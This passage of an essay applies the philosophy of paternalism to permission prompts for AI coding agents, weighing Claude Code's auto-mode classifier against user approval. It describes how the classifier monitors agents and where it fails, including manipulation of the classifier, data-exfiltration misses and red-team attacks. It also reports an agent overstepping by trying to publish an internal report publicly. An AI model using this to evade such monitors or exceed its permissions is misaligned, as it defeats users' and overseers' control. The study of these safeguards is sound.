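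After a user gives an answer like that, Ten's rule should protect them from more questions of the same sort, at least until something important changes, such as an update that lets the agent do more damage. Users can give this kind of answer by setting Anthropic's variable for skipping the deletion prompt. The reminder that Claude Code prints at startup is close to what Feinberg recommends for smokers, which is to remind them constantly but let them keep their cigarettes.

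### Conly's case against informed choice

Mill and Feinberg both assume that an informed choice about one's own affairs has authority. The philosopher Sarah Conly denies this in *Against Autonomy* (2013). In one of her examples, which resembles Mill's bridge, a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Conly would stop him, even if she had told him what it was and he refused to believe her. She thinks much ordinary self-harm is similar, because it comes from errors in thinking that information doesn't correct.

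Conly's evidence comes from psychology and behavioral economics. People are more willing to have the same medical procedure when it is described as having a 20 percent chance of success than when it is described as having an 80 percent chance of failure. Most drivers think they are better than average. Employees tend to stay in a pension plan if their employer enrolls them and tend not to join if they have to sign up, even though signing up is easy and they care about retirement. After decades of warnings, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she was writing.

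Expertise doesn't reliably help either. Conly reports that experts often trust themselves to spot the exceptions to a statistical rule and end up doing worse than people who follow it. If that carries over to software, it is a concern for full-auto settings, because experienced users choose them more often than beginners do. She also describes smokers who reason that because the first ten cigarettes did no harm, the next ten years' worth won't either. A developer who trusts full-auto after thirty uneventful nights may be reasoning in much the same way.

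Conly also attacks the line between informed and uninformed choices. A motorcyclist without a helmet may have read the injury figures and still only "sort of know" them, meaning he has never vividly imagined life after a brain injury. Conly says people live most of their lives in this state. She complains that Feinberg counts as involuntary many things people do quite willingly while not thinking very clearly. The complaint has some force, because soft paternalism permits nearly everything hard paternalism does if every common bias makes a choice less than voluntary, but leaves people to suffer from mistakes as predictable as the traveler's if biases don't count.

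Conly doesn't conclude that anyone may boss anyone about. She sets four conditions on justified coercion:

1. The activity must really work against the person's own long-term ends, and not just against ends that other people would like them to have.
2. The coercion must work, both in stopping the activity and in achieving the purpose behind the ban. Banning cupcakes to reduce obesity is pointless if everyone switches to layer cake.
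3. The benefits must exceed the costs, including the psychological ones.
4. No other measure may do the job more efficiently. Gentler measures don't win automatically, since people may prefer a rule to constant nagging.

New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants, which took effect in 2008, is her easiest example. After a year of persuasion, about half of restaurants still used them, but the share fell below 2 percent after the ban. Hardly anyone lost anything they valued, because nobody has a particular taste for trans fats.

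### Objections, and what her view would allow

In his review of *Against Autonomy*, Dworkin objects that Conly treats liberty as one good among many, to be traded off whenever that gets people more of what they want. He thinks we should honor some values as well as promote them. Just as defenders of democracy believe that badly informed people should have a vote, opponents of paternalism believe that people who are bad at making prudent decisions should usually be allowed to decide for themselves. He also gives examples of people who knowingly put something else ahead of their health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Competent patients have a right to do this, and Dworkin doubts that a view based on consequences can explain why.

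Another of his objections, that it is unfair to punish people for being imprudent, matters less for software. Developers are not fined for losing files, and Dworkin himself says the objection does not rule out technological fixes.

Conly answered several other critics in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Pugh had suggested that she covertly ranks people's ends, with health above pleasure. She replied that she relies on evidence of what people themselves care about more. She would leave alcohol alone because many people greatly value drinking. She opposes smoking because most smokers try to quit, and she would drop her opposition if that turned out to be false. Eyal had argued that caring less about one's future desires is not a bias. Conly answered that a driver irritated by a seat belt has, at that same moment, a stronger desire to get home safely.

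These are decent replies, but they make Conly's case depend on what the members of each group want, and members of the same group want different things. A ban that suits most smokers also binds the one who has thought it through and wants to smoke. Conly can weigh that person's loss against the ban's benefits, but for Feinberg the loss is enough to rule out the ban.

One can reject Feinberg's absolutism without going as far as Conly. Arneson argues that infringements of a right can be large or tiny, and that it is "fanaticism" to refuse even a tiny one that would prevent enormous harm to the person. This argument would justify a brief prompt before a catastrophic deletion, even for a user who had objected to it. Ten warns that people who call an imposition trivial tend to judge it by how much they themselves would mind it. Two minutes may seem trivial to a vendor, but less so to somebody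 with fifty sessions running overnight. Arneson's argument seems right about a single prompt that takes seconds, but it gets weaker each time the same person has to answer another.

Conly's conditions give mixed results for agents. A mistaken deletion of the home directory is rather like trans fats, since almost nobody wants one. Her view gives no reason to intervene in a disposable container, where the user loses nothing. Effectiveness is doubtful, because an agent that can't use `rm` may delete the same files with another program, which is the layer cake problem. Asking the user is less efficient than refusing the risky command and suggesting the guarded one, because the refusal prevents the same accident and lets the job continue. Her view therefore favors a well-designed hard stop over a question.

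It might also favor a more sweeping rule, under which a vendor refuses to start a full-auto mode outside an isolated environment. This would prevent many more kinds of loss than a list of dangerous commands. Conly would also not object in principle to removing Anthropic's new variable for users on ordinary laptops, if there were good evidence that most people who set it were defeating their own aims. Feinberg would object on behalf of any developer who understood the danger and still wanted the option.

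Who imposes such rules also matters. Conly defends coercion by a democratic state but opposes it by private individuals, who act without public input or expert review. Wertheimer asked her about institutions in between, such as the medical profession. She was torn, because patients cannot vote such bodies out, but was inclined to allow them some paternalism in certain areas. She said they should aim for rules that people can easily find out. A software company is in roughly this position. It usually gets less outside scrutiny than a profession, though its users can switch to a competitor. The unlisted prompts that Anthropic added in November do not meet even Conly's standard that rules should be easy to find out.

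## Claude Code's auto mode: replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Conly's conditions favor refusing a risky command over asking about it, if the refusal is accurate and the rest of the job can continue. Anthropic built auto mode, Claude Code's form of classifier review, on much the same idea. The company released it in March 2026 as an optional preview, presenting it as a safer alternative to bypass mode, and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. The August announcement included figures showing that people answer permission prompts badly enough to change the argument about waivers.

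### From proposed action to verdict

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sets out a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own "deny", "ask" and "allow" rules come first, though an "allow" rule can't exempt the deletion of a critical path or a write to a protected folder from review.
2. The agent may read files, and edit those in its working directory, without review. Protected folders are again an exception. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something elsewhere, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads.
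3. The classifier judges everything else, which mostly means shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations and the tools' output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by arguing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as evidence of what the user had authorized.

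A user's messages can also restrict the agent. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides the reason for it has passed. But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. In a long session it may condense the conversation and lose the message, so a user who wants a guarantee has to write a "deny" rule.

The review has two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. Adding the second stage also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

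The command that empties a build folder, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, brings up a prompt in bypass mode. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks a forced deletion if its target is a variable that nothing in the visible conversation has set. The block clears if the user names the folder, or if the agent writes out the full path and tries again. An agent working alone can therefore usually recover, and the classifier can evaluate the actual path without having to infer the variable's value.

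Claude Code lists blocked actions on a screen where the user can retry them with manual approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it pauses auto mode and goes back to prompting. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Users can't change either threshold. When a non-interactive run reaches one, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. In March, Anthropic ended such runs at this point, so it has since become more willing to let unattended work continue. A developer who leaves an ordinary terminal session overnight may come back to an unanswered prompt, unless they have set Claude Code to deny actions that would otherwise prompt.

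### What the mode takes from the user

Auto mode removes prompts, but it also overrides some permissions that users had set. When the mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad "allow" rules, such as those that permit any shell command or anything run through Python. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, stay in force, and the broad ones return when the user leaves the mode. An agent can do almost anything by writing a Python script, so a rule that allows every Python command would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier's review.

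Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 5 percent of active terminal users in June 2026 had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 percent had a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Each rule waives the user's approval for the commands it covers, and auto mode replaces that waiver with classifier review. Someone who read about this and chose the mode has no grounds for complaint. Someone who wrote a Python rule, never picked a mode and found their sessions starting in auto mode is in a slightly odd position, because their Python commands now get more supervision than before and nearly everything else gets less.

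Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain transfers of data, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To make such a transfer, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Either takes seconds for a user at the keyboard, but if the user is asleep, the transfer doesn't happen.

Blocking an agent from publishing data is easier to defend than most blocks, because the data often belongs partly to somebody else. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. An employee's waiver of this protection could hardly have covered publishing the employer's report. When a hobbyist wants to publish their own code, the same block protects only the hobbyist.

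The default rules also bar an agent in auto mode from starting another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` unless the user has authorized it. This seems right, since the user should decide whether to give up confirmations.

### A new default and a one-time question

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode for Pro, Max and Team users who had not set a default, and showed them a notice the first time. Users who had chosen another mode in their personal settings kept it, but Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. If they decline, their setting stays the same. Defaults that company administrators had fixed did not change, and Enterprise customers kept Manual mode for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

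This was very mild steering for someone who had chosen bypass mode. The flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` still takes priority over any default, and users are asked only once. A recorded "no" settles the matter, as an objection does for Ten's traveler. The push is stronger in Manual mode, where a prompt about a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which people see when they are most tired of being asked.

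The default is harder to justify for people who had never touched the setting. They had been approving actions one by one, and Anthropic in effect waived that step for them, which is almost the reverse of overriding a full-auto setting. The notice discloses the change, but on Beauchamp and Faden's account, going along with a proposal is not the same as authorizing it. Some of these users may have been happy to be asked before each action. Anthropic argues that the change makes them safer, but whether it does depends on how well they were using the approval prompts.

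Amazon introduced a similar feature in its coding agent, Kiro, in November 2026, but it gives users more control. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that the feature is off by default. When it is on, a model reviews only the actions that the user's own rules don't cover, and it can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Users who want no review can still choose `trust-all-tools`. Kiro goes back to asking the user after three steps in a row with a blocked action, much as Claude Code does.

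### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's main evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no harm.

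The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Combining the testers' judgment with the classifier's would have been only slightly safer than using the classifier alone, because it would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, which is below their average, so those commands seem to have been hard for people too.

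The testers also caught fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 13.6 percent rate probably does not apply to everyone. The testers had no code of their own at risk and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. A developer working on a live database has more reason to read the commands. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and the commands were not subtle. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. Even if the rate were three times as high for careful developers with their own code at risk, most of the dangerous commands would still get through.

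In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8 percent of tool calls in a sample week, and users approved 97.1 percent of those requests, according to Giri and Raina. A high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. The rejection rate for plans is stronger evidence. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they read and object when asked about what they want done, but much less often when asked about a particular command.

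The wording of prompts is probably part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105. In 80, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

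*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 62 percent were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but concern and awareness of the risks did not consistently go with more careful approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving actions without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action. These developers seem much like Conly's motorcyclist, who only "sort of" knows the injury figures.

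Experience may also make reviewers less attentive. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22 percent. Habit is a plausible explanation, because approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects and the agents' submissions had not become smaller, though some of the change could be earned trust.

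### The classifier's own mistakes

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions in this sample, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

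This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and people may choose manual approval for dangerous jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, the auto mode figure would look better than it should. The comparison also omits bypass mode.

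The figures in the March engineering post are worse. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 30 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it does not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

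Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as a standing one. Waivers raise the same questions about consent, and the classifier has no special ability to answer them. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

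Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across the whole set of attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so neither rate measures how often the classifier fails in normal use.

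Anthropic seems to have grown more confident in auto mode. In March it recommended using the mode in isolated environments, but a table in its current documentation lists the necessary isolation as "None". That is a big step for a classifier that reduces risk without removing it, especially as users may read "None" as a guarantee of safety.

### Rules that people write for themselves

A vendor could let users write permission policies in advance, which would avoid both constant prompts and a classifier's guesses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's eighteen actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading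 private messages, went beyond them.

Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model passed to them, including all seven unnecessary ones. A third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the unnecessary ones, those with the model's help blocked 54 percent, and those who wrote their own rules blocked about 40 percent. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule writers' rate was statistically different from the first group's but not from the second's.

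The rule writers mostly put off deciding by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that came back to them. Some had said beforehand that the assistant should never do certain things, yet they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that an "ask" rule returned to them. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked every unnecessary action with no downside, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They felt as much in control as everyone else.

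These results need some care because "unnecessary" meant outside the assigned task, and people may sensibly welcome help they didn't ask for. All 31 rule writers who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, which hardly shows that their rules failed to protect them. The study also didn't test a classifier like Anthropic's, since the model only decided what to ask about and never blocked anything. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the categories were broad. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the pattern was the same without them.

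Still, the study suggests that "ask" is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Its participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, though. When shown eighteen requests in plain language, they refused more than half of the actions they had not asked for. Prompts may work fairly well when they are few and readable. If so, the rare deletion prompt that remains in bypass mode would work better than the stream of requests in Manual mode, but the studies of coding agents don't measure how carefully people read a prompt they almost never see.

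### What a prompt is worth

The earlier arithmetic about pauses assumed that a pause always prevents the disaster. If people approve most disasters, a prompt is worth much less. Let *q* be the share of prompted actions that are dangerous, *d* the chance that the user catches a dangerous one, and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. On average, each prompt saves

*q* × *d* × *L*

and is worth showing only if this exceeds what the interruption costs.

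Suppose a dangerous action would cause a $5,000 loss. A prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, which costs about $0.25 at $90 an hour. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a user with the testers' catch rate saves 0.0001 × 0.136 × $5,000, or about $0.07, and the prompt costs more than three times what it is worth. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the same prompt saves $6.80 and is a bargain. The loss, the wage and the shares of dangerous actions are invented, but they make it easy to see what matters:

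| Share of dangerous actions | Saved per check at 13.6% caught | At 5%, as after 50 prompts | At 89%, the classifier's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.07 | $0.03 | $0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.68 | $0.25 | $4.45 |
| 1 in 100 | $6.80 | $2.50 | $44.50 |

At the testers' average catch rate, a prompt is worth showing if at least one action in about 2,700 is dangerous. After 50 prompts, the threshold rises to one in 1,000, because each prompt makes the user worse at answering the next one.

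The classifier saves more per check and also takes less of the user's time. Giri and Raina report that in Amazon's internal trial, the median review took under a second and about 97 percent of reviewed actions needed no answer from the user. About 2 percent went to the user. If those 2 percent included every dangerous action, the chance that an action shown to the user was dangerous would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 200, and a prompt would be worth $3.40 even to someone as inattentive as the average tester. No real model sorts that well, but the calculation is a good reason to let a model decide when to ask, and to bring the user back after repeated blocks.

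All of this assumes that someone is there to answer the prompt.

### Choosing when to check

The sum treats every action separately, but an agent's early mistakes can spoil everything after them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) work out when an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. They watched eight people supervise agents and noticed a common routine. People check whether the result looks right, and if it doesn't, they look for the first wrong step, tell the agent how to correct it and wait while it redoes the rest.

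Their model puts a time on each part. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes at step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *F*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time the user spends on the check, *P* is the probability that all the steps since *i* are correct, and *T*\*(*j*) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The sum runs over each step *m* where the first error could have happened, with probability *P*ₘ. An error there adds the time to find it (*D*ₘ), explain the fix (*F*ₘ) and redo the work up to *j* (*R*ₘ), after which the task resumes from the last correct step. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing the quickest next check for every possible starting point.

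Frequent checks waste time confirming correct work, while infrequent ones let a mistake grow. As the agent gets more reliable, *P* rises and the best interval between checks gets longer. In one of the paper's examples, where a five-step task has two unreliable early steps, the user should check after step 2 and again after step 3, but can then wait until the end.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 48 people using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checks timed by the model cut the average task time by 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds with checking only at the end to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early, but the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent slower when it came late.

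This is weaker evidence against full-auto runs, which leave all the checking to the end, than it first appears. Each of the compared tasks contained an error, and in a run without one, extra checks can only add time. The simulated agents got between 87.5 and 93 percent of steps right, so only about a third of tasks would have been completed without an error. A stronger agent needs fewer checks. The participants also stayed at the screen throughout, whereas people often use full-auto so that they can leave.

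Another of the model's assumptions is that a user who checks will notice the error. That is reasonable for someone comparing a shopping cart with a list, but Anthropic's testers approved six out of seven dangerous commands. With a realistic catch rate, checks would be less useful in the model unless the agent asked about results that people can judge. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that the agent should ask early, about the plan, and then leave the user alone.

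Zhou and colleagues count only time, though they acknowledge that deleting a file or messaging the wrong person can do far more harm than losing the minutes needed to redo a step. They suggest that future work consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. A model that measures only time can't by itself justify imposing such a check on a user who has declined it, but it can show that the user would probably finish sooner with the check, which is a reason to offer it.

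### How well developers judge their own gains

Someone who accepts the risks of full-auto usually expects to work faster in return, but people can misjudge that benefit too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial involved 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

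Conly could use this result. The participants were experts working on their own projects, and they were still mistaken after doing the work. If people can be so wrong about whether a tool saves them time, their confidence that full-auto is worth the risk may also be unreliable.

That result is old, however, and concerns weaker tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI made returning developers 18 percent faster and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster, though both estimates were compatible with no gain. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. With the models of late 2026, a developer who says that agents save time is very likely right, though perhaps not about how much. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported speedup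 was threefold, but METR (2026) gave tentative reasons to think that people were overstating their gains.

The trial also gives little support to letting someone else decide. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39 percent, and machine learning experts predicted 38 percent, so both groups were further off than the developers. A vendor that overrides a user because people misjudge their own interests needs evidence that it judges those interests better. Anthropic has some evidence of this for dangerous commands, but the studies provide none on whether an unattended night's work is worth the risk to a particular developer. The trial measured time, and people who misjudge how fast they work can still be right about which files they could lose without serious harm.

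### The argument for waiving prompts altogether

If people approve permission prompts without reading them, the prompts give them little protection. Anthropic takes this as a reason to replace the user's approval with a classifier. It is just as good a reason to let people turn the prompts off, since they would lose little by doing so.

In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, argues for skipping permission prompts. He thinks that someone who approves actions out of habit is already in bypass mode but still has to sit at the keyboard. He would instead limit what the agent's credentials allow it to do, as companies do with staff. Nobody reads every script an employee runs, but the company's systems refuse requests the employee has no right to make. Fisher worries more about a colleague who relies on prompts than about one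 who skips them, because the first probably has credentials on the machine they wouldn't trust the agent with, and will eventually make a mistake.

He overstates the case a little. Choosing bypass mode doesn't force anyone to restrict their credentials, and plenty of people use it on ordinary laptops. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to figures Anthropic published in August, and 13.4 percent of Kiro's terminal sessions started with every tool trusted. It seems unlikely that all those users had first set up a container or restricted their credentials. For those who hadn't, the classifier is probably an improvement, and asking them once whether they want it is helpful.

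Fisher's argument works much better for informed developers who run full-auto in a disposable container, with backups and without valuable credentials. Nobody compared auto mode with this group. Anthropic compared its classifier with testers clicking through prompts and with manually approved sessions, and Yan studied people outside the software industry. In the sum above, *L* for these developers is the few minutes it takes to rebuild the container, so even a classifier that caught everything would save them almost nothing.

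If the false alarm rate from March still held, the classifier would wrongly block about twenty calls in a run of 5,000 tool calls. That could be enough to interrupt the user, because Claude Code pauses auto mode and starts asking for approval again after twenty blocks in a session.

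## Browser warnings and hospital prescribing alerts: nudges and hard stops measured

Browser makers and hospitals were choosing between warning people and blocking them long before people supervised AI agents. Some measured the results on people whose own accounts or patients were at stake. The usual defense of warning people is that a designer can't avoid influencing users, and might as well do so for the users' benefit.

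### Defaults that nobody can avoid

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave this defense its best-known form. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine a company cafeteria director who finds that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange it to make them better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein call the first policy paternalistic, because she is trying to influence people for their own good, but they doubt that anyone would recommend the other two. The first policy also forces nobody, since customers can still take dessert. This definition of paternalism is looser than Dworkin's, which requires interference.

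Their main example is automatic enrollment in workplace pensions, which Conly also uses. In one study they cite, it raised initial enrollment from 49 to 86 percent. Some rule has to cover employees who never return the form, and it doesn't have to be that they save nothing. Requiring everyone to choose is itself slightly paternalistic, because many employees would rather not decide.

An agent has to start in some mode, so its vendor has to choose one for new users. That is a fair defense of having a default, including the auto mode in which Claude Code now starts. But it applies only to users who haven't chosen a mode. Once a user has picked a full-auto setting, the vendor can't justify steering them by saying it had no alternative.

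Thaler and Sunstein suggest three ways to set a default when nobody can measure its effect on welfare: copy what most people would pick if they had to choose, require a choice, or use the default that the fewest people leave. All three are ways of finding out what people want, and none justifies reopening the decision of someone who has already said what they want. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, in a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging*, they ask readers not to confuse a nudge with a "noodge", a Yiddish-derived word for a persistent nag. A prompt that keeps coming back after the user has answered it is closer to a noodge.

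### Steering that bypasses deliberation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that deliberate influence is different from unavoidable influence. In a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if an unplanned arrangement would have swayed people just as strongly. They contrast this with persuasion, where someone who argues with you may succeed because of a warm smile but is at least trying to give you reasons.

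According to Gingerich (2015), Hausman and Welch think that a nudge which undermines people's control over their own deliberation is, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. They add that citizens may find open coercion easier to monitor. Users have the same difficulty monitoring vendors, since a developer can find a documented block and complain about it but may never notice that the vendor made one button gray.

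One reply is that there is often no deliberation to bypass, because people would probably have acted without thinking anyway. Sunstein finds this plausible for many nudges in a foreword reproduced on Economist Channel's *Ethics of Behavioural Science Policy* (2016). In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but adds that a designer can exploit this by letting them guide themselves toward the designer's ends.

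Deciding which choices need correcting is also difficult. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited mental ability and full self-control. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that behavioral economics itself finds no stable ranking of preferences underneath people's mistakes. If so, a vendor can't simply assume that a user who chose full-auto has an underlying preference for caution.

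Sunstein's reply works well for someone who has never opened the settings, but it is weakest for a developer who read the documentation, set up a container and then turned off confirmations, because that developer deliberated.

### The dispute over average effects

In 2022 researchers disagreed sharply about whether nudges work. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled the published studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. They also found moderate publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high.

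Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that the bias was the main finding. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence for nudging remained. Szászi and colleagues used another method and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

The methodology blog Data Colada argued that the pooled studies have so little in common that their average is meaningless. This seems right to me, at least for design decisions, because an average over pension forms and cafeteria shelves is of very little use to a vendor designing a deletion prompt. Given this dispute, nobody can defend a particular prompt by saying that nudges work in general. They need evidence about that kind of prompt, and browsers have produced a lot of it.

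### Certificate warnings in the field

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate to prove its identity. If the certificate fails the browser's check, an attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it shows a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

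In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through between 7 and 23 percent of warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). They clicked through 33 percent of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2 percent in Chrome.

These results are better than laboratory studies had led people to expect. Two earlier experiments with similar Firefox warnings had found click-through rates of 55 to 80 percent. In one of them, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an Internet Explorer experiment, 53 percent of all participants clicked through a warning at a bank's site, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers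 were less careful than developers whose own code is at risk.

Akhawe and Felt doubt that the gap in click-through rates between the browsers arose because Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome only one. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox and still had higher click-through rates. About 85 percent of people who reached Firefox's last confirmation went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning, and that further clicks rarely change it. The decision is often quick, as 47 percent of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

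Part of the gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates may come from repeated warnings. Firefox by default remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite its warning. Firefox would record one refusal and one click-through, a rate of 50 percent. Chrome would record one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90 percent, even though the user's preferences are the same. Where agents keep asking about something the user has already decided, repetition may also partly explain high approval rates for their prompts.

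Skilled users seem to ignore some warnings more often. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may have more confidence in their computers, be more curious about the blocked site, or "feel patronized by warnings".

### A redesign that changed behavior more than understanding

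Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back. Their new text replaced technical terms with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal information. Their new design used a bright blue button for going back and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced".

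They tested the changes on users of pre-release versions of Chrome, with over 4,000 warnings for each version:

| Warning | Share of warnings at which users turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design on gray | 58.3% |
| New text, new design on yellow | 53.3% |

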